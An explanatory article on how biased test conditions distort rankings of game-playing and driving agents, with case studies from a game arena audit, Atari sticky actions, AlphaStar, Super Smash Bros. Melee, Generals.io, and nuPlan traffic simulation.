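Playing more games in the old arena would have reduced the noise but not the bias. Subtracting each seat's average advantage from the old results wouldn't have corrected them either, because a seat doesn't simply add a fixed amount to an agent's score. A missing candidate can change the agent's move, which changes the opponent's reply and every position after it. Finding out how the game would have gone with a fair list therefore requires playing it.

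The control couldn't provide the correction either, because it measured the combined effect of home, colour and turn order for only one policy, and the effect might differ for another, as in the example with Petra and Ender. The developers kept the old data and its checksums so that readers could trace the earlier reports, but barred anyone from using the data to rank agents, choose changes to them, measure home advantages or estimate the benefit of extra computation.

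A later check raised a separate doubt about the ranking. The developers gave the four named agents the same 61 positions, and all four chose the same move in each one. Their supposed styles mostly broke ties between moves that a shared formula had already scored. The agents did differ in the older games, where Petra earned height bonuses more reliably than the others and Alai's play was more random. But these differences are small, which makes it harder to attribute a large lead to a better strategy.

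### Games without a winner

Of the 360 control games, 106 reached the turn limit without finishing. Statisticians call such observations right-censored because measurement stopped before the outcome occurred. The leader at the turn limit might have lost if play had continued.

OverGrid's *Ending a game is a rule not a shortcut* measured how often an early judgement gets the winner wrong. In 192 matched games, the developers compared the older rules with a new one that ended games on a nearly full board after three rounds dominated by recaptures. The number of games reaching the turn limit fell from 77 to 6, but the new rule also cut short 40 of the 115 games that would have finished naturally. In 12 of those 40, the leader it picked was not the eventual winner.

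These mistakes could also affect a ranking, because they affected some agents more than others. The rule's chosen winner matched the leader of the continued game in 76.6% of all the games it judged early, but in 59.1% for the worst-affected policy. A stricter version, which waited for six rounds, left all 115 natural finishes alone but resolved only 5 of the 77 games that had reached the limit. The developers rejected both rules.

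Leaving out the unfinished games can mislead too. Suppose two agents play 100 games and only 40 finish, and the first agent wins 28 of those, or 70%. If it tends to win quickly and lose slowly, it might win only 20 of the other 60 games if they were played to the end. It would then have won 48% of all the games, and the other agent would be slightly better. The seat table has the same weakness because it leaves out nearly a third of the control games.

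Some of the project's early experiments had almost no finished games. OverGrid's *Our first hillclimb had no finish line* covers 348 games that all stopped after 40 turns. The developers could see changes in score or running time, but not who would have won. In *Lookahead is a tiebreaker*, they let 12 games run for up to 120 turns to compare two search methods. Only three finished, and one method won two of them. The developers now record completed games, judged games, games that reached the limit and failures as separate outcomes.

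### A lead that disappeared

Small samples caused problems even when the developers matched the conditions carefully. OverGrid's *Autoresearch needs a contract* describes 7,776 two-player games played to test possible improvements. In each comparison, the old and new versions had the same maps, seeds, hands, seats and number of candidate moves.

One change altered how an agent estimated the cost of reaching a height square. The new version followed connected routes across the board, where the old one used a simple grid distance. The developers measured the difference in score between matched games:

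| Test | Score difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First test, 3 groups of seeds | +0.84 | −5.17 to +6.84 |
| Confirmation, 12 new seeds | −0.35 | −1.10 to +0.39 |

The sign changed, but the two results don't contradict each other, because the second interval lies inside the first and both include zero. The first test was compatible with a substantial gain or loss, while the second, if its interval is reliable, rules out anything more than a small gain. The change may have made no difference, and the developers dropped it.

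Another change, meant to put more pressure on an opponent, gained 0.47 points in a short test with three seeds and lost 0.69 in a deeper one with six. Between these two tests, the developers also changed the length of the games and the number of candidate moves, so any of these differences, or chance, could explain the reversal. The first test of either change provided very little evidence for adopting it.

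The campaign also included 864 games run with the wrong settings. The developers had requested a limit of 60 candidate moves, but the program's minimum was 100, so it silently used its default of 800. The developers excluded those games from every estimate of strength and made the program reject invalid limits before a run starts.

### Was the old order wrong?

The published results don't show whether the repair would change the order of the agents. The project's lab page, OverGrid's *Good game AI begins with honest measurement*, describes the findings and the history of the work, but the written account doesn't rank the same agents both before and after the repair. The audit shows that the old ranking was uninterpretable, but Ender may still have been the best two-player agent.

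OverGrid's *Ender the policy that finally spoke* reports the closest thing to a second measurement. In a new set of 504 two-player games, Ender took 0.481 of the match points in those that finished, well below its earlier 0.700. The drop is not good evidence that fairer conditions lowered Ender's score, because the opponents and scoring method differed, 242 games reached the turn limit, and a preliminary test still showed a severe home bias. The developers also appear to have run these games before they finished making the arena fair under rotation.

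The developers' later tests compared new versions of Ender with the existing one, not Ender with the other named agents. In one test of 336 matched pairs, a version that searched a wider variety of moves gained 0.30 percentage points in match points, with a 95% interval from −1.79 to +2.68. It gained 4.17 percentage points against Bean but lost 7.14 on a map called Bigger. The developers did not count this result as an improvement.

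None of these results measures strength against people. The lab page lists a comparison with expert and beginner players as future work, and the only human evidence so far is individual observations. In OverGrid's *The move a player caught*, a player circled a height square that Petra had left alone and asked whether Petra could have taken it or stopped someone else from taking it. The developers couldn't answer because they had only the board from several turns later, without Petra's hand or the list of moves it had considered. They began saving that information and rewrote the candidate list to include a wider range of moves for every agent. It is still unknown whether Petra now beats more people or more programs.

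## What happens when game agents lose advantages that real play does not allow?

OverGrid's developers repaired their arena but did not publish rankings of the same agents from before and after the repair. Researchers on other games have come closer to that comparison by removing one advantage at a time, such as a faster connection, a game that repeats exactly, a view of the whole map or instant reactions. Removing an advantage often lowered scores but less often changed the agents' ranking, and few experiments checked the new ranking in real play.

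### A faster connection

DareFightingICE, a fighting game for AI research, runs at 60 frames a second, so an agent has 16.66 milliseconds to receive the game state, choose an action and send it back. If it takes longer, it misses the next frame. Developers can write agents in Java or Python. Both kinds use the same software to exchange messages with the game, but the messages take longer in Python.

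Nimpattanavong, Nguyen and colleagues measured the difference in delay between Java and Python using an agent that only passed messages back and forth (*Achieving Fairness in DareFightingICE Agents Evaluation Through a Delay Mechanism*, 2023). A round trip averaged 0.465 ms in Java and 0.807 ms in Python, a gap of about 2% of the time allowed for a frame.

To test whether such a small gap could affect results, they rewrote BlackMamba, the winner of the 2021 competition, in both languages. They then set its processing time to several levels, and each version fought 96 rounds against the same sample opponent. The score combined both fighters' remaining health, who won and how quickly.

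The Java and Python versions did about equally well with 15.15 ms of processing per frame, but the Java version did better once processing time reached about 15.5 ms. The Python version then still averaged only 16.35 ms in total, though an occasional slow frame could push it over the limit. Adding a 0.35 ms delay to the Java version eliminated the gap.

Both versions used the same algorithm, so neither was the better player, and the delay only removed a false ranking. The researchers tested one agent against one opponent. To show the reversal of a true ranking, they would have needed two different agents, such as a strong Python agent that lost to a weaker Java agent only because of its connection.

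The bias would also affect few agents. Without the added processing time, BlackMamba needed little more than 1 ms per frame. Elaborate agents that use nearly all the available time are at risk, so an uncorrected contest would tend to undervalue complex Python agents. And if a developer planned to deploy the Python version over the same slow connection, its disadvantage would be real, and delaying the Java version would hide it.

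### A game that repeats exactly

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers use to run its games, every game originally began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of actions, without using the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) demonstrates this with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores everything it has tried in a tree, replays the best sequence found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier test with a different scoring protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

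Under their remedy, called sticky actions, there is a 25% chance on each frame that the game ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action. If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, that action takes effect a third of a frame late on average, or about 6 ms. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the software's documentation, 25% was the highest rate at which human testers couldn't detect lag.

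Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods, DQN, which trains a neural network on images of the screen, and Sarsa, a simpler learner that uses hand-designed image features. Each method trained for 50 million frames, and its reported score is its average over the last 100 games.

| Game | Brute, exact | Brute, sticky | Sarsa, exact | Sarsa, sticky | DQN, exact | DQN, sticky |
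|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute fell from first place to last. It was already last in the other three games, so the points it lost there did not change the winner.

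The two learning methods also swapped rank in Space Invaders, where Sarsa led by 50 points in the exact game and trailed by 104 with sticky actions. The 50-point lead may have been luck, since it was smaller than the standard deviation of Sarsa's results, which was 86. The 104-point deficit is about three times the standard deviation of either method, so it is less likely to be luck.

All three methods learned from scratch under sticky actions, so the table compares training methods and doesn't show how already trained agents would do. An earlier experiment by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, helps answer that question by comparing two versions of an agent across 61 Atari games. One had memorised its moves in games that repeated exactly, and the other had trained with some randomness. The memorising version did better when the games repeated exactly,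 but it did significantly worse under several kinds of mild randomness, while the other held up better.

There is good reason to trust the ranking with sticky actions more than the old one. Hardly any real system repeats itself exactly, so a memorised sequence of actions would soon fail outside the simulator. The Brute's score would matter only to someone who wanted the best sequence for one fixed game.

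The kind of randomness matters too. Some researchers start each game with a random number of idle steps, but the game is fully predictable after that, so an agent can still exploit a bug that needs perfect timing. Others delay actions by a random amount. This makes falls more likely than sticky actions do in Q\*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. With sticky actions, an agent can cancel a jump by choosing to do nothing before its character lands at the edge, and the earlier action will probably stop in time. With a random delay, the earlier action continues until the delay is over.

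Atari evaluations still don't all use the same settings. Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists two versions of each game in the current software. One follows Machado and colleagues' advice and has a 25% chance of sticky actions, while the other, which the documentation calls the most popular, has none. According to the documentation, sticky actions can lower an agent's performance, so anyone comparing two training results needs to check the settings first.

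### A view of the whole map

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of its *StarCraft II* agent, describes two matches against professional players. AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) and then Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), each by five games to none. In those games it still had a view of the whole map.

Oriol Vinyals, a member of the DeepMind team, said in an online Q&A that they had given AlphaStar the wider view mostly for computational reasons, because a game without camera moves takes the agent only about 1,000 moves.

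After these matches, DeepMind trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat a prototype of it in an exhibition game. The results look like a clear effect of the constraint, with ten wins before it and a loss after it, but several other things had changed:

- The exhibition was a single game.
- The prototype had trained for 7 days, whereas DeepMind ran the league that produced the earlier agents for 14.
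- MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar.
- DeepMind had used a different agent in each of the first ten games, so the exhibition also tested a new agent with its own strategy. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a *StarCraft* community site, says that this agent massed a single type of unit, the Stalker, and that MaNa defeated it with careful scouting and an army of Immortals.

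DeepMind's internal ratings provide a better comparison. DeepMind trained two new agents against the same league, one with the camera and one without. The agent with the camera improved quickly and was almost as strong as the other after seven days, with a rating above 7,000. DeepMind took this as a sign that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or the wider view.

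The ratings don't fully support that conclusion, because they came from games between agents, and a wide view might be worth more against people, who can't watch two battles at once. The averages for clicking speed can also mislead. AlphaStar made 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, but DeepMind later added a note that AlphaStar's effective rate in short bursts was sometimes higher than either player's. TLO's use of rapid-fire keys also inflated his figure.

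The full paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), reports more controlled tests of agents that had only learned to imitate human games. With the camera, such an agent won 87% of its games against the strongest standard program built into *StarCraft II*, and without the camera it won 96%.

AlphaStar's developers also trained agents under different limits on the rate of actions. The normal limit was 22 actions in any five seconds. These tests used one map, one pairing of the game's three races and a shorter training run. Each agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength used in chess, came from 11,000 games against a set of test agents.

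| Action limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 0% (cannot act) | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Tight limits made agents weaker, although halving the limit made almost no difference. Surprisingly, looser limits also made them weaker. The agent with the normal limit rated 148 Elo points above the agent with no limit, which means it should score about 70% against that agent under the standard Elo formula.

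An agent with no limit can act as slowly as a limited one, so its weaker play must have arisen in training. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have focused more on refining their control of individual units and less on learning varied strategies. They didn't test this explanation. They also didn't report what happens when an agent trained without a limit plays with one, which would show how much a finished agent depends on its speed.

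The later AlphaStar that reached the top league on the public ladder played under both the camera restriction and the limit on actions, according to DeepMind's October announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019). DeepMind did not report a ladder rating for an unrestricted version, so nobody can tell from the ladder how much the restrictions weakened AlphaStar against people.

### Human reaction times

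In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained an agent to play *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a fast fighting game with an active professional scene. The agent learned by self-play, meaning games against copies of itself. It received the game's state directly from memory and could act every 33 ms. The researchers took it to two tournaments and reported results against ten ranked professionals. It came out ahead against each of them, with 65 knockouts to their 36 in total. All these games used one character and one stage.

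People take about 250 ms on average to react to something they see. In a follow-up paper, *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) gave agents a similar delay by putting their actions in a queue. Each new action joins the back of the queue, and the game carries out the one at the front, so every action takes effect a fixed number of steps late.

When agents trained on six Atari games with delays from zero to 333 ms, longer delays significantly lowered scores in five of the games. The results for Ms. Pac-Man were slightly mixed. Agents that trained against *Melee*'s built-in opponent also learned more slowly and ended with lower scores as the delay grew. These tests show that delay makes the games harder, but they all used the same learning method, so they can't show whether delay changes how different methods rank. The shooting game with the Golden Gun and the Klobb does show that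 delay can change which strategy is best.

A delayed agent has to choose an action without knowing what the situation will be when the action takes effect. In *Melee*, a character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or recovering from a hit, and the best action depends heavily on which one. The agent does know which of its own actions are still waiting to take effect. But if it treats every combination of waiting actions as a separate situation, a delay of four steps multiplies the number of situations by about 8.5 million for an agent with 54 possible actions, like the 2017 agent.

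Firoiu and colleagues therefore gave some agents a model that predicts the near future. The model starts from the latest state the agent has received and applies the first action waiting in the queue to predict the next state. It repeats this for each remaining action, and the agent then chooses its move for the final predicted state. The designs with and without the model differ only when there is a delay, because otherwise the queue is empty and there is nothing to predict.

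At a delay of about 200 ms, whether prediction helped an agent depended on the opponent. Against the built-in opponent, the predictive agent did slightly worse than the agent without prediction. That opponent was easy to exploit, and the predictive model was slower to run and train, so the simpler agent made more progress in the same time. When the agents trained against each other, the predictive agent won by a wide margin. It also clearly beat an agent that predicted only half of the delay.

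Changing the opponent reversed the ranking, even though the delay stayed the same. A developer who tested only against the built-in opponent would have rejected the design that did better in the harder contest.

A final test used a human opponent known as Professor Pro, the top player in the UK and 41st in the world at the time.

| Agent | Delay | Training time | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
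| Without prediction | 200 ms | 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| With prediction | 200 ms | 3 days | 3 | 5 |
| With prediction | 233 ms | 10 days | 2 | 5 |

The games against Professor Pro agree with the contest between agents and disagree with the test against the built-in opponent. The predictive agent at 200 ms also had less than half as much training as the one without prediction. But there were very few games. Even if the two agents at 200 ms were equally good, there would be a 15% chance that all three wins in their 14 combined games went to the predictive agent.

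Prediction also takes time to compute. With a delay of nine steps, or about 300 ms, the predictive agent couldn't keep up with the real game, so it couldn't play people. A simulator that waits for each decision would hide this problem, just as the older trading simulator hid it for slow algorithms.

Researchers have since found ways to use slower models in real time. In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2025), Riemer and colleagues run several copies of a model with staggered start times, so that actions arrive at regular intervals even though each takes a long time to compute. In a real-time simulation of Game Boy games such as *Tetris*, they used models many times larger than earlier methods allowed. Each action is still based on the state of the game when its computation began, so the method works less well when the game changes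 unpredictably in the meantime.

### A joystick that takes time to move

A queue may be a reasonable model of a person's reaction time, but a robot's delay comes partly from moving its arm. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot*, a project page, describes a Stretch 3 robot that played the Atari game *Pong* with a real arcade joystick. Its author measured a delay of about 300 ms (standard deviation about 50 ms) for the stick to move to its neutral position.

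The author calls the usual queue the wrong model for this. If an agent alternates between up and down on every step, a queue delivers the same rapid alternation to the game, only later. A real joystick can't alternate that fast, because the arm needs far longer than one 33 ms step to move the stick, and the stick has to pass through neutral on the way. So when the agent switches from down to up, the author's simulator continues the down action for a few frames, applies no action for a few more, and then starts the up action.

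At first each change took a fixed nine frames, but the policies came to depend on the exact timing. The author then collected about 1,100 delay measurements from an hour of robot movement and had the simulator sample its delays from a distribution fitted to them. The rewards below are differences in points, with a maximum of 21.

| Simulator used for training | Training steps | Final reward in that simulator |
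|---|---|---|
| No delay | 3 million | about 20 |
| Constant delay | 50 million | about 18 |
| Random delay | 500 million | about 14 |

The ranking of the learning algorithms changed between the two simulators with delay. With a constant delay, QR-DQN and a version of PPO with a memory of earlier steps performed best. With random delays, only ordinary PPO learned to play.

According to the page, training with a constant delay did not lead to good performance on the robot, and the policy trained with random delays performed best there. That policy had the lowest reward in the table, so a developer who picked the highest training score would have chosen poorly. But the page doesn't give robot scores for several policies, so it doesn't show that any of them ranked differently on the robot. The three rewards also come from different simulators, and a score of 14 in the hardest may well reflect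 a better policy than 20 in the easiest.

The winning policy found a position from which it could beat the game while barely moving. The author says it "essentially broke the game". This apparent loophole also worked with the physical joystick, so the points it earned were not specific to the simulator.

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes another robot, which moves an ordinary Atari joystick and watches the game through a camera. It takes about 165 ms to respond to a change on the screen, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action. That is more than 25 times the average delay from sticky actions, so doing well with sticky actions is little evidence that an agent can cope with a physical controller.

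The machine learned six games directly, over about 145 hours without human help. Javed and colleagues also tested how well policies learned on one robot transferred to another, and reported that even small differences between learning and deployment can significantly lower performance. Their main experiments used one learning algorithm, so they don't show whether the ranking of competing algorithms would change.

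### Can a contest with a machine be completely fair?

Canaan, Salge and colleagues argue that it can't. Part of their case is a list of seven differences between programs and people. They also consider what would happen if someone tried to remove these differences one by one.

One approach is to give the human player whatever the machine has. A chess program can use stored openings and try out moves in its memory, so the human could have a book of openings and a spare board. But this approach has no obvious limit. If the human may use any tool, they could use a copy of the program, and the same algorithm would then choose the moves for both sides. The opposite approach is to take away the machine's advantages. But everything a program does is calculation, so a critic could object to each method in turn until no machine victory counted.

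An agent that matches people in one respect can still have a large advantage in another. Canaan and colleagues cite OpenAI's agents for the team game *Dota 2*, which reacted in 200 ms. The AI researcher Mike Cook noted that the agents still interrupted spells and coordinated their attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. An agent that works from screen pixels has a similar advantage, because it can judge distances much more accurately than a person can.

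The argument is strong against inferring human-level intelligence from a victory in a game, but it matters less to a developer who is comparing two agents. A partial constraint can test one explanation for an agent's lead, even if the agent still differs from a person in many other ways. Sticky actions showed that the Brute's lead in two games depended on exact repetition, and the 0.35 ms delay showed that the Java version of BlackMamba led because of its connection.

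Canaan and colleagues also accept that unfair benchmarks have value. They observe that after a program reaches an important milestone, researchers usually make such systems less dependent on fast reactions or human expertise. AlphaStar's developers did this when they added the camera and tightened the limit on actions.

But removing one advantage doesn't always bring a contest closer to a test of skill, because other differences may have been offsetting it. Suppose a program and a person are equally skilled, but the program gains 10 points from its speed and loses 8 because it lacks common sense. It wins by 2 points. If the organisers remove only the speed advantage, it loses by 8, which is further from the tie that equal skill should produce.

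The camera version of AlphaStar could target places outside its camera view more accurately than a person can, but places inside the view less accurately. Vinyals and colleagues write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between people and computers. They settled the match conditions with professional players and staff from Blizzard, the game's publisher, and described the remaining differences from human play.

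## Does success against simulated opponents and traffic carry over to people?

The ranking of the *Melee* agents with and without prediction reversed when they faced a different opponent, although the rules and the delay stayed the same. Opponents are as much a part of a simulator as its physics, so a simulator can follow every rule of a game exactly and still rank agents wrongly if its players behave differently from the people the agents will meet. The same applies to the other cars in a driving simulator and to a language model playing a customer.

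### When the order depends on the opponents

Elo ratings give each player a single number, and of two players, the one with the higher number should do better against any third. In a game where that holds, developers can rank agents by testing them against almost any opponent. Stronger opponents lower every agent's score but, apart from chance, don't change the ranking.

In other games, strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, which game theorists call a non-transitive relation. Suppose a strategy game has three styles of play. A rusher attacks early and beats an expander, which is still building its economy. The expander outgrows and beats a defender, and the defender stops the rusher's attack and beats it. The stronger style in each matchup wins 70% of games, and each style wins half its games against its own kind. The table shows each style's results against three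 groups of opponents. A different style makes up 60% of each group, and the other two make up 20% each.

| Agent | Mostly expanders | Mostly defenders | Mostly rushers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rusher | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Expander | 50% | 58% | 42% |
| Defender | 42% | 50% | 58% |

If the simulated opponents are mostly expanders and the real players mostly defenders, a developer who trusts the simulator will deploy the rusher, which is the worst of the three agents against the real players. The rusher's simulator-specific gain is +16 points, and the other two agents have gains of −8 each. Running more simulated games would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Against equal numbers of each style, all three agents score 50%, so an overall average would hide the fact that each style beats one of the others and loses to the other. A table of results for each pairing would show this, and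 a developer who knew how often people play each style could weight the pairings to match.

Many game agents learn by self-play, so they train against opponents that resemble themselves. Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, warns that an agent that meets only its latest copy may overfit to that opponent and cycle between strategies. But theory gives some reason to hope that self-play will work against strangers. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses and the rules treat both sides alike, an equilibrium strategy does at least as well as any opponent on average. In the example, an agent that picks one of the three styles at random before each game wins 50% against any group. Self-play may approach such a strategy in a large game, though nobody can compute the exact equilibrium to check. An equilibrium strategy is also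 guaranteed only not to lose on average, so another agent may win more often against people who play badly.

### Tron players on the internet

An early experiment tested this with the game *Tron*, in which each player steers a vehicle that leaves a solid trail and loses by hitting a trail or a wall. The agents were produced by coevolution, in which a population of programs improves by competing against itself. After many generations, the best agents played people on a website. Funes plotted the strength of agents and people in *Distribution of Players* and found that the agents ranged from very bad to very good.

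Funes concludes that there is a "reality gap" between playing robots and playing humans. Every agent on the website had already been among the best against other agents. He argues that if this had guaranteed success against people, the agents would all have been nearly as good as possible, with strengths in a narrow range.

The spread shows that success against agents did not guarantee success against people, but it is weaker evidence of ranking reversals, because agents from early generations may have been worse than later ones against both programs and people. The plot also includes players with only a few games, and their noisy ratings would widen the spread. A direct test would compare each agent's rank among agents with its rank among people. Still, some agents were strong against people, and the developers had to have them play people to find out which.

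### A self-play agent on a public ladder

The result for *Generals.io* is more encouraging. Two players expand across a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares, most of which they can't see, and each tries to capture the other's base, called a general. Both move at once, and each turn lasts half a second, so the fast reactions that help a program in a fighting game matter less here.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It learned only from wins and losses against its current self, without imitating human games. To check their simulator, they replayed 10,000 ranked games from the live site, totaling 3,884,961 turns. After every turn, every square of the simulated board matched the board produced by the site's own engine.

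The researchers then entered one fixed version of the agent on the public ladder for two months, from April to June 2026. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. Its win rate fell as its human opponents got stronger, but it stayed well above half:

| Rating of human opponents | Games | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
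| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 100 or more | 158 | 69.6% |

Including games up to 20 September, the agent beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. One of them played the same fixed agent 256 times, which left plenty of opportunity to look for a counter-strategy, but the results suggest that the player didn't find a reliable one.

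The ten weekly standings are weaker evidence than ten separate tournaments would be, because ratings carry over from week to week. Straka and colleagues therefore recalculated everyone's ratings from 173,776 ranked games, using two rating systems with three settings each. The agent came first every time. But under the Elo setting that gives the most weight to recent games, they estimated a 25% chance that some other player was at least as strong as the agent.

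### Did the simulator also rank the variants correctly?

The ladder results show that one agent trained in the simulator was very strong against people, but the researchers compared variants of their agent only in the simulator, so the results can't confirm that it ranks agents correctly.

For example, they had to choose between the network's latest parameters and a running average over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. The average might play better against varied opponents because it keeps some behaviors that the latest version lost when its training opponent stopped testing them. In simulated games late in training, the averaged version was rated 32 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 55% of games against the latest version. The researchers deployed the averaged version, and the latest one didn't play on the ladder during those two months.

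Testing whether the two versions would rank the same way against people would have taken a long time. If the 32-point lead held on the ladder, the other version would have won about 80% of its games, compared with 82.5% for the deployed agent. Each version would have needed about 1,500 games for a gap of that size to exceed the usual margin of error, and the deployed agent played fewer than that in two months.

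An earlier project by Straka allows a rough comparison between larger steps. The first version, which imitated human games, reached about the top 150 on the ladder, and self-play raised it to about the top 100. The final version reached the top 25 after adding rewards for gaining land and army and training against several past versions of itself. Agents with the extra rewards also beat the one without them in 71.9% of simulated games, so the ranking was the same in the simulator and on the ladder. The self-play version without the extra rewards resembled the rusher. It attacked constantly, which worked well against many people, but players who knew how to defend and build a lasting advantage could beat it.

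Ladder positions also depend on who else is playing. Straka notes that other developers have since built on the published agent and simulator, and that the agent had slipped to second place by the time of writing. Arnold's (2026) agent also slipped, in a 2026 competition whose organisers changed the rules of *Generals.io* so that entrants couldn't simply reuse existing programs. It came third of 116 after the first week, then fell to fifth of 157 as other entries improved. The creator of the top entry also had the top-ranked program on the live site. This suggests that a developer's methods can succeed under two sets of rules, but not that a single agent would keep its place when the rules change.

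### Fair starts and the rules in force

The perfect replays test movement and combat but not how the simulator creates new maps, because each replay begins from the recorded board. Separate tests check that the two generals start far enough apart, that a path connects them, and that the numbers of mountains and castles are right. They don't check whether each player has a similar amount of open land nearby.

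Since February 2025, according to the site's *Version History*, the live game has used "Spawn Fairness" on two-player ladder maps to limit how much the land around the two generals can differ. Custom games have a slider for it, where 0.0 means the old rules, 0.5 is reasonably fair and 1.0 is extremely fair.

Setting a simulator to 1.0 could change which agent ranks first, though a developer might choose it because even starts give the cleanest test of skill. Suppose agent E beats agent F in 56% of games on even maps but only 42% on uneven maps, because F copes better when one side is cramped. Both agents get the cramped side equally often. A simulator with only even maps would rank E first. But if half the maps on the live ladder are uneven, E wins only 49% of games there, so F is slightly better.

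For deployment, the simulator should therefore copy the rule in force, even if a fairer one exists. Until the ladder changed in February 2025, a simulator with balanced starts would have been less realistic than one without them, but now it is more realistic. Such rules can change often. In April 2025, the site's developers also changed the order in which simultaneous moves take effect, so that a piece chasing another always catches it and a defender moves before an attacker. Straka and colleagues validated their simulator against the September 2026 version of the live game and excluded games from two weekends when the ladder ran optional map features.

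### Scripted traffic and learned traffic

In driving, the other players are the people in nearby cars. A self-driving car's planner chooses the car's path, given the positions of other road users. Researchers often compare planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The simulator starts from a recorded scene and gives the planner control of one car for 15 seconds. It then scores the drive from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort, and gives a zero if the planner causes a collision or the car leaves the road.

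nuPlan offers two kinds of traffic, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes. Other cars can replay their recorded paths, in which case they ignore whatever the planner does. Or they can follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a short formula for a car's acceleration, which Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

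Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car in front and s\* the desired gap. The constant a is the car's maximum acceleration, and δ sets how sharply acceleration falls as the car nears v₀. On an empty road, the last term almost vanishes and the car speeds up to v₀. When the gap gets too small, the last term dominates and the car brakes.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) formula doesn't include cars in the next lane. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) explain that this distorts scores in both directions. IDM cars are passive and leave large gaps, which an aggressive planner can exploit. But they also ignore a planner that is trying to merge, or brake too hard after it merges, which can lower the score of a planner that merges sensibly.

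The researchers replaced IDM with SMART, a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict how every car in a scene will move next. They tested 13 planners with both kinds of traffic. The table shows results for seven of them on ordinary scenes, on a set of harder scenes, and on lane changes in dense traffic. IDM appears both as traffic and as a planner, since the same formula can drive the test car.

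| Planner | Ordinary, IDM | Ordinary, SMART | Hard, IDM | Hard, SMART | Dense, IDM | Dense, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 | 66 | 29 |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 | 62 | 46 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 | 16 | 27 |
| GameFormer | 82 | 78 | 70 | 62 | 28 | 37 |
| IDM | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 | 63 | 53 |
| PlanTF | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 | 74 | 42 |
| DTPP | 64 | 62 | 47 | 47 | 73 | 24 |

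The order of the planners hardly changed on ordinary scenes, although Hagedorn and colleagues write that IDM traffic distorts planner rankings. Of the 78 pairs formed by the 13 planners, only one strictly reversed by rounded score. PDM-Open went from 55 to 53 and overtook GC-PGP, which fell from 56 to 50. CaRL, which learned by trial and error in nuPlan's simulator, moved from a three-way tie for first place to a one-point lead. On the hard scenes, two pairs reversed. The Diffusion Planner overtook GameFormer, and PlanTF overtook the IDM planner. None of these three pairs had been more than 3 points apart.

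In dense traffic, 22 of the 78 planner pairs reversed order. DTPP dropped from second place to ninth, and the simple IDM planner rose from fourth to first. But this test had only ten scenes, so a single failure could lower a planner's score by up to 10 points. Many of the lane changes were also nearly impossible, and the rule-based planners did relatively well partly because they did not attempt them. CaRL was trained with IDM traffic, and Hagedorn and colleagues interpret the drop in its score from 66 to 29 as a sign that it depended on that traffic.

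On ordinary scenes, the ranking of PlanTF, which learned by imitating human drivers, and the IDM planner depended on the kind of traffic. PlanTF led 85 to 76 with replayed traffic, according to scores from earlier papers. The two tied at 77 when the other cars followed IDM, and PlanTF trailed 72 to 77 when SMART controlled them. *CaRL* (2025) also reports that imitation planners generally did reasonably well with replayed traffic, as in their training, but had difficulty when other cars reacted. On the hard scenes, SMART traffic had the opposite effect and put PlanTF ahead of the IDM planner.

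### Which traffic, and which scenes?

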